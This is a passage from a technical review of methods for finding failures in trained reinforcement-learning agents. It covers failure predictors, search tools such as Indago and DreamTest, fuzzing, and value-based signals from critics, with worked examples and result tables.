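If the tester can name a rare kind of start, it is better to reserve some tests for it. Fifty ramp starts would produce about 25 failures. Multiplying that failure rate by ramps' known 0.1% share of starts would give a contribution of 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, with a standard error of 0.007 points. The tester can then use the predictor to allocate the remaining tests among aisles and corners.

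### Do later failures resemble earlier ones?

The method works well when the finished policy fails in the same situations as the earlier checkpoint, and in the same proportions, but less often. The warehouse robot is far from meeting this condition. Between the two checkpoints, its failure rate fell 200-fold in aisles but only 8-fold in corners, and it rose on ramps. If f were g(x)h(θ), it would have changed by the same factor everywhere.

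Some evidence suggests that agents share weaknesses. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, reports that mazes altered to make one navigation agent fail also made others fail, even agents with considerably different network architectures. If failures carry over between separately trained agents, they plausibly also carry over between checkpoints of one agent. But a maze that defeats several agents shows only that some failures are shared, not how many are unique to one agent.

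Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested whether adversaries trained to make earlier versions of a system fail helped against the next version. Their adversaries acted against the system throughout an episode, which is a different task from choosing a start. One experiment used ten saved versions of an agent crossing a grid, each better than the last. Reusing the old adversaries roughly halved the adversary training needed for some versions. In another experiment, a simulated car had a blind spot that shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions, and reuse cut the training needed for some versions to less than a tenth.

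This approach suits the car because its blind spot narrowed but always pointed the same way, so each version shared some failures with the one before. When Corso and Kochenderfer used equally capable grid agents that faced different walls and rewards, the same method needed more training than starting from scratch. They had to add a step that learned to translate each old adversary to the new system. The head start from old adversaries also shrank as the saved versions improved, which suggests it will be smallest for the finished policy, where a tester most wants it.

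How the tester reuses old knowledge also mattered. Fine-tuning, which here meant retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary, gave a good start but ended up performing worse than an adversary trained from scratch in three of the four experiments. Old failures seem to work better as one source among several than as the only starting point.

Uesato and colleagues recognise that the predictor, f, may be wrong about the final agent. In the search, they therefore keep the tests varied by drawing a fresh random set of starts each time and picking the one predicted to be worst, instead of looking for the worst start overall. Smaller sets spread the tests more widely. In the estimate, a poor predictor affects only efficiency, because the weights keep the average correct as long as f stays away from zero.

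The first answer is weak because the experiments by Uesato and colleagues measured the time to the first failure, and a search can do very well on that measure while missing a whole failure region. In the warehouse, picking the highest-rated of 1,000 starts would send nearly every test to a corner. The first failure would come after about 10 tests instead of 625, but the search would never test a ramp. Uesato and colleagues write that more sophisticated methods may be much better at covering diverse regions.

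The second answer is correct, but the warehouse case shows that it can mean little for a single evaluation. The experiments give it some support. If the predictor had missed a region holding more than two-thirds of the risk, its estimates would usually have fallen below a third of the true rate, and they did not. But this check would not have detected a missed region holding 31% of the risk, because an estimate of 69% of the true rate is well within the limits.

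### Noticing that the assumption has failed

An evaluation's own statistics are poor evidence that it is reliable. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns that a sampler can produce many failures, all with moderate weights, and so appear reliable when it is not. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) explains that the results look the same as they would if the failure region were smaller. A tester therefore needs evidence beyond the tests the predictor chose.

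The easiest check uses only the training log. The tester trains a predictor on the first part of training and tests how well it predicts failures in a later part. If failure regions mostly shrink, the predictor should still rank starts fairly well by risk, even though its predicted failure rates are too high. If the policy lost a skill during the later period, failures will appear among starts with low predicted risk. The tester should split the log by time, because a random split puts episodes from every period on both sides and lets a predictor score well without predicting anything about a later policy.

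This check cannot detect a change that happened after the last logged episodes, or one that affects only starts too rare to appear in them. The second check is to run the final policy on some starts with low predicted risk. The tester groups the results by predicted risk and compares each group's failure rate with the prediction. For the warehouse robot, starts with a predicted risk of 80% fail 10% of the time, those at 2% almost never fail, and those at 1% fail half the time. Training should lower failure rates, as it did in the first two groups. The third group's failure rate shows that the old ranking no longer applies.

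A few runs can be enough if the tester picks them well. Two ramp starts have a 75% chance of producing at least one failure, and five have a 97% chance. But a random sample of low-risk starts would be no use, because the predictor rates both aisles and ramps as fairly safe, and aisles outnumber ramps by almost a thousand to one. The tester has to spread the sample across different kinds of start, which requires already having thought of ramps as a separate kind.

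## Searching for failures that the log does not contain

A tester who ranks a random set of starting configurations by predicted risk can only find failures in that set. When a configuration has dozens of settings, random sampling may never produce a dangerous combination. The tester can instead use the failure predictor to build new configurations, changing existing ones step by step to raise the predicted risk. Biagiola and Tonella wrote a tool called Indago that does this, and later researchers have extended it and used it as a baseline.

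### How Indago builds a test

Indago first trains a failure predictor on the log. The predictor is usually a small neural network that maps a configuration to a number between 0 and 1. The checkpoint is not an input, so a failure from the middle of training counts as much as one from the end. Because failures are rare in the log, a network could achieve a low error by always predicting a pass. Indago therefore weights each episode by N/(2n), where N is the number of episodes and n is the number with the same outcome. In a log of 1,000 episodes with 20 failures, each failure has a weight of 25 and each pass a weight of about 0.5.

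If the log has too few failures even for this, Indago can train a regressor to predict how close an episode will come to failing. The rest of the method stays the same.

1. Start from a random configuration or from a recorded failure.
2. Make several altered copies, and reject changes that break the rules of the task. In Parking, for example, no parked car may stand in the target space.
3. Score the copies with the predictor, and keep whichever has the highest predicted risk, including the original.
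4. Repeat until the time runs out. Biagiola and Tonella allowed 5 seconds in Parking and Humanoid and 30 seconds in DonkeyCar.
5. Run the agent on the resulting configuration in the simulator to see whether it really fails.

This procedure, called hill climbing, can get stuck at a configuration that no small change improves, so Indago also offers a genetic algorithm that works on a population of configurations. The algorithm combines parts of two good configurations, such as the target space from one car park and the parked cars from another, then alters the results and keeps those with the highest scores. It also replaces the worst members of the population with recorded failures, or with random configurations if there are none.

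A recorded failure can be a useful starting point for the search even if the final agent succeeds in the same situation. Biagiola and Tonella give the example of a car that once failed to park because another vehicle stood beside the target space. The agent has since learned to park there, but it may fail again if the car also starts facing the wrong way.

Indago can choose its changes at random or use the predictor's gradient, which measures how a small change in each setting would affect the predicted risk. When it uses the gradient, it alters the setting with the largest effect, in the direction that raises the predicted risk. If that setting is the car's starting angle and its gradient is positive, Indago increases the angle. For a yes-or-no setting, such as whether a parking space is occupied, the gradient is only a rough guide, because no small change is possible.

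### What Indago found

The classifiers were not very accurate. Precision, the share of flagged configurations that had failed, was 24% in Parking, 62% in Humanoid and 25% in DonkeyCar. Recall, the share of recorded failures that the classifier flagged, was 17%, 48% and 12%. Biagiola and Tonella accepted low recall in exchange for precision, because a search only needs a direction to move in. A false alarm wastes one simulator run. But low recall matters more to someone who wants to find every failure region, because the search moves away from any failure that the classifier scores low.

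The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests. All four Indago rows use gradient-guided changes.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking random configurations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random starts | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search from random starts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
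| Genetic search from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing from old failures. It found about 9 failures per task on average, compared with 6 for ranking, hence their headline figure of 50% more. Genetic search from old failures found far more failures, but they were less varied.

Much of the advantage came from the recorded failures. Genetic search from random starts found no more failures than ranking did on any of the three tasks, and hill climbing from random starts beat ranking only on Humanoid. In Parking, replaying the recorded failures triggered 31 failures, more than either kind of search. Replay triggered 13 in DonkeyCar but only 1 in Humanoid.

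To test whether the predictor was useful without good seeds, Biagiola and Tonella replayed the recorded failures of the agents they had trained on easier versions of the tasks. Replay triggered 1 failure in Parking, 1 in Humanoid and 2 in DonkeyCar. The regressor had found more failures on each task with hill climbing from random starts. The predictor had therefore learned something about difficult configurations that still held after the agent had mastered the ones in the log.

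To check whether the agents could have avoided the failures, they also resumed training on the failing configurations that each method had found, and the agents learned to complete all of them. The original policies were therefore suboptimal on these configurations. This does not show that one policy can handle both these configurations and all the others, since extra training on a few cases can make an agent lose other skills.

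### Measuring variety, and searching for it

Twenty failures may all have the same cause. To measure variety, Biagiola and Tonella grouped similar failing configurations into clusters, and separately grouped the paths the agent took in the failed episodes. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the clusters) / log₂ k,

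where p is the share of the method's failures in a cluster and k is the number of clusters. It is 0 if all the failures are in one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly. If a method finds ten failures in four clusters, split 7, 1, 1 and 1, its coverage is 100% but its entropy is only 0.68.

In Parking, genetic search from old failures found 27 failures with an entropy of 0.02 across the configuration clusters, so nearly all of them had similar configurations. Hill climbing found only 13, but with an entropy of 0.93. In DonkeyCar, genetic search found 42 failures on very different tracks (entropy 0.98), but the car's paths were much less varied (entropy 0.13). Looking only at the tracks would therefore greatly overstate how varied these failures were.

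Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) made variety part of the search in *The Pursuit of Diversity*. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, scores each configuration on its predicted risk and its distance from the tests already chosen. It discards a configuration if another is no worse on either score and better on at least one. It can then choose the riskiest remaining configuration or the one with the best trade-off between the two scores. Choosing by trade-off usually found more varied failures.

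Across 50 runs in Parking, Indago-Nexus found a median of 10 failures of 7 kinds, compared with 14.5 failures of 5 kinds for Indago's genetic search. In DonkeyCar it found 5.5 kinds instead of 3, and in Humanoid both tools found only one. Indago-Nexus also reached its first failure 18% sooner in Parking, 36% sooner in Humanoid and 67% sooner in DonkeyCar. The DonkeyCar figure is the least certain, because Bartlett and colleagues did some of those runs on a different machine, where the runs finished considerably faster.

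For the warehouse robot, the distance score could matter more than the predicted risk. A predictor trained on the halfway policy's episodes would steer nearly every search toward a corner. Once the tester has chosen many corner starts, a ramp start would score well on distance despite its low predicted risk. The search would pick it only if the tool gave distance enough weight relative to risk.

### Other kinds of predictor

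Indago's network uses only the start of an episode, though the log usually records every step. *Surrogate Reloaded* (van den Wildenberg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, replaced it with an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, and trained it on the paths of cars in Parking. During the search, the LSTM received only the starting configuration, since a new test has no path yet. Its precision was 11.5%, less than half that of Indago's classifier, but 34.6% of the genetic search's tests failed when it used the LSTM, compared with 30% when it used Indago's classifier. The failing configurations were also much more varied.

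Precision was a poor guide here because it depends on one cut-off, while a search depends on how the predictor orders configurations. The benefit may not have come from learning about long sequences, because the best LSTMs trained on only two steps per episode.

No single predictor seems to be best for every task. Xu and colleagues report that a later version of Indago-Nexus, published in May 2026, compared five predictors on the same three tasks and found that the best one depended on the task. In their own experiments, a polynomial model, one of the simplest they tried, ranked configurations better than Indago's neural network in Humanoid and DonkeyCar, but worse in Parking.

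### DreamTest predicts the whole episode

Xu and colleagues' DreamTest makes fuller use of the recorded steps. It uses them to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an episode, and then plays out each new configuration in that model instead of the simulator.

1. The model turns the configuration into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the situation at the start.
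2. It predicts the agent's next action.
3. It updates the hidden state, with some randomness, so that one configuration can lead to different episodes.
4. It predicts the chance dₜ that the episode ends at this step, and a score yₜ for whether such an ending would be a failure.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

The chance that the episode ends at exactly step t is

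eₜ = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁)dₜ,

and the risk score for one predicted episode is the sum of eₜyₜ over all steps. DreamTest averages this score over several predicted episodes. Any probability left over at the last step counts as an ending there.

Suppose an episode has three steps, with d = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and y = 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The chances of ending at each step are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the risk score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.045 = 0.47. Taking the highest y would give 0.9, even though the episode has a 0.55 chance of ending at another step. When Xu and colleagues used the highest y instead of the weighted sum, DreamTest's accuracy in Parking fell by three quarters.

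The accuracy measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw this curve, a tester sorts the configurations by predicted risk and moves a cut-off down the list, recording precision and recall at each position. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area equal to the failure rate, which is the baseline for comparison. The table uses outcomes from rerunning the final agent.

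| Ranking | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (base rate) | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| Indago's classifier | 0.061 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Polynomial model | 0.049 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |

DreamTest's area is about 9 times the base rate in Parking but only about 3 times in the other two tasks. Its lead over the polynomial model in Humanoid is small enough to be due to chance.

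Playing out the episode helped most when the outcome depended on what the agent did along the way. When Xu and colleagues instead predicted failure directly from the trained model's representation of the configuration, the area on the recorded labels fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar but only from 0.210 to 0.205 in Humanoid. They suggest that a humanoid's starting pose and speed largely determine whether it falls.

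The predicted episodes don't have to be exact. In DonkeyCar, a predicted car sometimes drove past the point where the real one crashed, which lowered the risk scores but could leave their ranking unchanged. The scores are therefore not estimates of f(x), and a tester should calibrate them before using them to allocate tests for importance sampling.

DreamTest also had difficulty with situations missing from the log. For target spaces that never appeared in its Parking training data, it gave a failing configuration a higher risk score than a passing one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Indago's classifier did worse than random, at 43%.

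DreamTest never runs the final policy during its search. It imitates the actions in the log, which come from earlier versions of the agent. In the warehouse, it would probably simulate ramp starts using a policy similar to the halfway one, and so rate ramps as safe. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real policy inside the world model in future work. This might reveal the lost skill, provided the log contains enough ramp episodes to show how the robot moves on a slope.

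### Rediscovered failures

A search that starts from a logged failure can return that failure unchanged, and the simulator then merely reproduces it. The predictor was trained on the logged failures and tends to give them high scores, and both of Indago's algorithms keep a configuration if they find none that scores higher.

This is why Xu and colleagues count only novel failures. They treat two configurations as the same if all their settings match after rounding to four decimal places. They allow each method 50 simulator tests. The DreamTest rows in the table use the average predictions of ten trained models.

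| Novel failures in 50 tests | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest, genetic search | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best result with any other ten-model predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random testing and fuzzing | under 1 | 4 at most | under 1 |

In DonkeyCar, genetic search with DreamTest produced 36.8 failures on average, but 33.0 of them were exact replays of recorded failures. The other 3.8 nearly all showed the same behaviour, falling into 1.1 clusters on average. Ranking found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters. Genetic search therefore found less than a third as many new failures as ranking, although its total was about three times as high.

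Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accuracy made this worse, because an accurate predictor keeps the search in the dangerous area around an old failure, while a less accurate one lets the search move away and find new failures.

The same problem may affect the earlier Indago results, because Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure. Their largest count, 42 in DonkeyCar, also came from genetic search with old failures as seeds. They did not report how many of the 42 were already in the log, so readers cannot correct the figure from the published results. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Parking, Indago-Nexus found 5.7 novel failures in 50 tests, hardly more than the 5.4 from a genetic search with one copy of Indago's network.

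Exact matching is a weak test of novelty. In Parking, moving the starting position of the agent's car by a millimetre can make an old failure count as new. Counting clusters of behaviour helps, but the result depends on how many clusters the tester chooses. Xu and colleagues repeated the count for every number of clusters from 2 to 40. DreamTest with ranking covered the most clusters at nearly every number in Parking and Humanoid, but in DonkeyCar some other predictors covered more when the clusters were few and broad.

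The comparison with random testing in DonkeyCar is less reliable because the newly generated tracks were probably easier than those in the log. The final agent failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks. At that rate, 50 random tests would find about 6 failures, but they found fewer than one. Comparisons between predictors are safer because they used the same search procedures. Averaging ten models also accounts for part of DreamTest's success. A single DreamTest model found at most 12.7 novel failures in Humanoid, compared with 11.7 for a single polynomial model.

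A team still needs to know about rediscovered failures, but a tester should report them separately because replay can find them without a predictor.

### Searching without a training log

Fuzzing randomly changes test inputs and keeps the promising results for further changes. MDPFuzz (Pang et al., 2022) applies fuzzing to agents. It starts with random configurations and measures how much a slight change to each one affects the agent's return. It then alters the most sensitive configurations more often, and keeps an altered configuration if it lowers the return or leads the agent through unfamiliar states. Unlike Indago, MDPFuzz has to run the agent on every candidate.

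*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In one task, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the simulation overwrote the saved state. Later tests began from states in which an episode had already ended.

A study reimplemented MDPFuzz and tried it on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests in each. Fuzzing found more failures than random testing in six of them. It did no better in the seventh, landing a spacecraft, where only about 0.5% of starts failed. MDPFuzz's main feature, the check for unfamiliar states, did not help. A simpler fuzzer without it found at least as many failures in every task, and the check more than doubled the running time in all but one.

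Fuzzing did poorly in the comparison by Xu and colleagues partly because they allowed only 50 simulator runs, whereas Mazouni and colleagues used 1,000 just to fill the initial pool. Fifty runs is a reasonable limit for a physical robot but a very small one for a fast simulator.

Another approach uses what people know about the task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) presents Prior Random Testing, in which the tester names the most difficult value of each setting, such as a high starting speed for a robot that has to balance. The method tries those values early and places each new test in a sparsely tested part of the space of settings. It uses neither a training log nor the agent's rewards.

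They applied it to four agents that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. The table shows the average number of tests up to the first failure.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

These counts leave out the 2,000 passing tests in MDPFuzz's starting pool. Including them would bring its total in Mountain Car to about 2,100. The saving in Humanoid may also be overstated, because the 20 random searches seem to have been unlucky. The Humanoid agent failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 890 tests on average. Compared with 890, Prior Random Testing saved about 41% of the tests.

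Lin and colleagues explain the differences by how reward relates to failure in each task. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns the same reward, so a fuzzer cannot distinguish a near miss from an easy pass. In Lunar Lander, some safe starts earn low rewards and draw the search away from the failures. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failure region and lead the fuzzer to it. The human tester was slightly wrong about Mountain Car, expecting the car to have most trouble when it started from rest in the valley, but the failures were some distance up the slope.

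Biagiola and Tonella saw a related effect in DonkeyCar. Hill climbing with random changes found 3 failures when every track had to have at least three curves, one of them sharp, but only 1 without that rule.

Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with a predictor trained on a log. For the warehouse robot, human judgement could easily do better than such a predictor. A tester who suspected that slopes were difficult would try ramps in the first few runs, while the halfway policy's records would lead testing towards corners.

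### Choosing a search method

No search method was best on every task, so a short trial with the tester's own agent is more useful than a published ranking. The trial below assumes that each simulator run takes a lot of time or compute.

1. Replay the recorded failures from the later part of training, and count the ones that still occur separately from anything a search finds.
2. If the log contains at least a hundred or so failures, train a predictor, rank a few thousand new random configurations and run the agent on the top 50. The smallest log that Xu and colleagues used had 132 failures. With fewer, train a regressor if the task has a good measure of distance from failure.
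3. If small changes usually produce valid configurations, run 50 more tests from hill climbing that starts from old failures. Otherwise stay with ranking. In DonkeyCar, hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours because it kept producing invalid tracks, while ranking took about half an hour.
4. Compare the two methods by novel failures and by kinds of behaviour, and spend most of the remaining tests on the better one. Fifty tests can be enough to see a difference. With DreamTest, hill climbing found more than twice as many novel failures as ranking in Parking, and ranking found more than twice as many as hill climbing in DonkeyCar.
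5. If there is no usable log, begin with the conditions that people expect to be difficult and spread the other tests evenly. Use fuzzing if runs are cheap and the reward falls gradually as the agent gets closer to failure.
6. Even with a good log, keep some tests for difficult or rare conditions named in advance.

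## Using value estimates to find weak states

A stored critic lets a tester rank every state in a log without running the simulator. But return is only indirectly related to failure, and the critic's estimates tend to be least accurate in situations the policy rarely encounters.

### What each signal points to

| Signal | Calculation | What it points to | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | V(s) | Risk | A safe state far from the goal |
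| Sharp fall in value | V(s) − V(s′) from one step to the next | Risk that has just arisen | The critic was too optimistic a step earlier |
| Large action gap | Highest Q minus lowest Q | Importance | The policy reliably picks the right action |
| Temporal-difference error | Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′)) | Ignorance: the critic has not learned the value | An outcome that depends on chance |
| Disagreement | Spread of several critics' estimates | Ignorance | A state that the policy handles well anyway |

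A low value directly indicates a high risk of failure only in undiscounted success-or-failure tasks. In other tasks, it may just mean that the goal is far away. A low value also doesn't distinguish a hopeless state, such as the icy square, from one where the policy could do better.

A sharp fall in value can show when an episode went wrong, and that moment is a natural place to restart from. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in success-or-failure tasks, the expected change in value after an action is that action's advantage. A single fall may still be bad luck, and some real mistakes cause hardly any fall. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to control a robot arm by writing code. A successful grasp raised the critic's predicted chance of success by a median of 0.058, but a failed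 grasp lowered it by only 0.0075, probably because the robot could usually try again.

The action gap measures how much the choice of action matters. In the icy column, moving down from s2 is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0, so the gap is 0.9 even for a perfect policy. The gap is 0 on the ice. A state with a large gap is a good place to test whether sensor noise or a small disturbance can make the policy choose the wrong action.

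None of the five signals measures suboptimality. The closest estimate available from a critic is the difference between its highest Q-value and the Q-value of the action the policy chose. If the critic is accurate, this difference is a lower bound on the suboptimality gap, because an optimal policy does at least as well as taking the better action once and then following the current policy. But actor-critic algorithms train the policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value, as *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) describes, so the difference can be close to 0 even in states where the policy is bad.

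*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) gives an extreme example from simulated tumour treatment. A rule-based teacher cured the simulated patient, while a policy trained with a critic failed. In 96% of the states along the teacher's successful path, the critic assigned a higher value to the failed policy's action than to the teacher's. A tester who relied on those Q-values would have concluded that the teacher was making the mistakes.

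The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the critic's estimate at one step with the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the action the policy takes at the next step. On a step with no reward or discounting, the error equals the fall in the critic's estimate. A large error may therefore mean that the situation became worse or that the critic's earlier estimate was wrong.

### Generating states with extreme values

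Ranking logged states can't find a situation that is missing from the log. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generated new states instead. They first trained a generator, because directly adjusting pixels to get a particular output from an agent's network produced images that looked nothing like the game.

1. They ran the agent with 10% random actions and recorded 10,000 frames.
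2. They trained one network to compress each frame into a code of 100 dimensions and another to rebuild the frame from it. The training penalised differences in the pixels that most affected the agent's decision, and any change in the agent's output on the rebuilt frame. A third penalty kept the codes close to a normal distribution, so that random codes would also give plausible frames.
3. They started from a random code and adjusted it by gradient descent until the rebuilt frame had the Q-values they wanted.

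To find states that looked bad whatever the agent did, they lowered a smooth version of the highest Q-value,

(sum of q × e^(βq) over the actions) / (sum of e^(βq) over the actions),

which approaches the highest Q-value as β grows. To find states where the choice mattered, they increased the difference between this quantity and the matching smooth minimum.

Weighting the pixels mattered because a small object can decide a game. In Pong, an agent given only frames rebuilt by an ordinary autoencoder scored −8, compared with 14 on real frames. The full method restored the score to 14. In Q*bert it recovered only 31 of 64 points, so the rebuilt frames still lacked something the agent needed.

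In Seaquest, a submarine game, they generated states in which the agent gave a high value to each action in turn. Many of the frames showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, even for actions other than going up. This suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air, and in rollouts it did die mostly from suffocation.

Rupprecht and colleagues then trained agents in a driving simulator to go fast without hitting pedestrians. They generated frames that would make one agent brake, and some showed empty roads, which revealed that it braked unnecessarily. Another agent trained among careful pedestrians, who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Its low-value frames showed traffic lights, other cars and intersections, but never the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that this agent had not learned how serious such a collision was. When they tested it among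 pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, the car ran into them.

This discovery depended on a person noticing what was missing. If the critic has never learned that a situation is bad, ranking states by low value will not find it. Rupprecht and colleagues didn't measure how often the car hit someone or what share of generated states led to failures, so the study shows that the method can expose a flaw but not how reliably it does so. Most generated frames were new, with 73% differing from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. A new frame can still show an impossible situation, and a tester has to recreate the pictured state in the simulator before running the agent from it.

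### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

It is tempting to use TD error to judge where a critic is accurate, since it needs no extra rollouts. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain why this fails. Averaging the TD error of an action over everything that can happen next gives the Bellman error,

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)].

What a tester wants to know is the value error, Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Qπ(s, a), where Qπ is the policy's true value. The true values have no Bellman error, so Qπ(s, a) = E[r + γQπ(s′, a′)]. Subtracting this equation from the one above gives

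ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

The Bellman error is therefore a difference between two value errors, and errors in the same direction mostly cancel. With a discount of 0.99, a critic that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If each estimate is too high or too low by 1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1. Both critics are off by 1 in every state, but the first has a Bellman error a hundred times smaller. A critic that is too high by 100 everywhere also has a Bellman error of 1.

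The value error at a state is the expected sum of the Bellman errors from that state onward, discounted like rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant Bellman error of 0.01 produces a value error of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. At the same discount factor, if the average absolute Bellman error is 1, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

That range applies even when the data cover every relevant state. When data are missing, the value error has no upper limit for a given Bellman error. Fujimoto and colleagues use an example with two states, s0 and s1. The only action in s0 leads to s1, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The log contains the step from s0 to s1 but no steps from s1. Suppose the critic gives s0 a value of 99 and s1 a value of 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bellman error at s0 is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, although the estimate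 is wrong by 99. Multiplying both values by a thousand would still give a Bellman error of 0. If the critic instead gives s0 its correct value of 0 and s1 a value of −100, the Bellman error at s0 is 99.

Cancellation also occurred in their experiments. They trained critics on a single 1,000-step episode of HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, and compared three training methods. The first directly minimised the Bellman error. The second, fitted Q-evaluation, adjusted the estimate at each step while holding the next step's estimate fixed. The third trained the critic on the returns that followed each step.

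| Training method | Average Bellman error | Average value error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the Bellman error | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Observed returns | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The order was not reversed in every task. In Ant and Humanoid, training on observed returns gave the lowest value of both errors.

The mismatch was larger when the data came from a slightly noisier policy than the one under evaluation. In Humanoid, minimising the Bellman error gave a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53 and a value error equal to 69% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 138 but a value error of 3%.

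A large Bellman error means that the value estimate at the current step, the next step or both is wrong, but both can also be wrong when the error is small. The Bellman error can help compare critics trained by the same method if the test data come from the policy itself. Under those conditions, its correlation with value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 across five tasks for the critics trained to minimise it.

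### Overestimation and seldom-visited states

Shared errors are common because many algorithms cause them. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, and the critic independently estimates each at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten is almost always 0.6. An algorithm that uses the highest estimate as the state's value will overestimate that value by 0.1, and training then passes part of the error to the states that lead there. Training a policy to maximise the critic's estimates has the same effect, since the policy moves toward actions whose values the critic overestimates.

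Experience corrects some of these errors. If the policy often takes an overrated action, the lower-than-predicted returns enter the training data and reduce the estimate. In a state the policy seldom visits, there are few such returns, so the critic's estimate depends mostly on how it generalises from other states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that a policy searching for high predicted returns can find and exploit errors in a learned model of the environment.

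Suppose the warehouse critic learned the value of ramps from the halfway policy and, because ramps are rare, has barely updated that estimate since. It would still value a ramp start at 0.99, although the true value is now 0.50. If its other estimates are accurate, it values corners at 0.90, so ranking states from lowest value to highest would put corners ahead of ramps, even though the policy fails five times as often on ramps. Flagging only states valued below 0.95 would miss the ramps.

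A critic can also overestimate because its training method leaves out failures. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds this in contrastive critics, which learn from examples of goals the agent later reached to estimate how likely it is to reach a given goal. The standard method discards the information that some episodes ended early in failure.

The usual remedies for overestimation are to average several critics or use the lowest estimate, as *UACER* (2025) describes. Using the lowest can make the estimates too low. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared critics trained this way with the actual returns of frozen policies. On HalfCheetah, three critics that predicted a range of returns were too low by 50 to 88 points on average. Their 80% intervals contained at most 5% of the actual returns. Correcting for the average error raised this to between 92% and 97%.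 If such an error is about the same in every state, the critic can still rank states correctly, but a fixed cut-off such as "value below 100" means little.

### What disagreement among critics can miss

*CARE-VI* (2026) models a critic's error as a bias plus a random fluctuation. The bias comes from limited data and the network's limitations, and the fluctuation comes from randomness in training. Separately trained critics can differ in their fluctuations but may share a bias, especially if they learned from the same data or target values, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Disagreement can also reflect randomness in the environment, such as sensor noise, which *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns against mistaking for missing knowledge.

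Disagreement among networks could help find weak states because networks should differ most on inputs unlike their training data. *UNIQ* (2026) cites research on ensembles that supports this, but notes that the scale of disagreement depends on the task. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), however, found that disagreement tracked error least well away from familiar data. Among five networks trained to predict what happens next, disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with prediction error when the actions came from the task policy, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. These were world models rather than critics, but a tester looking for unfamiliar states has the same problem.

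*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that early disagreement between two critics in one run predicted how much critics from separate runs would differ (R² = 0.77 across 18 tasks). This helps identify tasks with unstable value estimates, but it doesn't show which states are doubtful because the study compared whole tasks.

In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) tested whether disagreement between agents' value estimates finds failures. They trained teams of agents with a shared reward, so the agents' estimates of the same situation should roughly agree. Their method, DisQ, runs an episode only if the agents' highest Q-values at the start differ by more than they do in about 90% of random starts. An episode counted as a failure if its return was among the lowest 5% in random testing.

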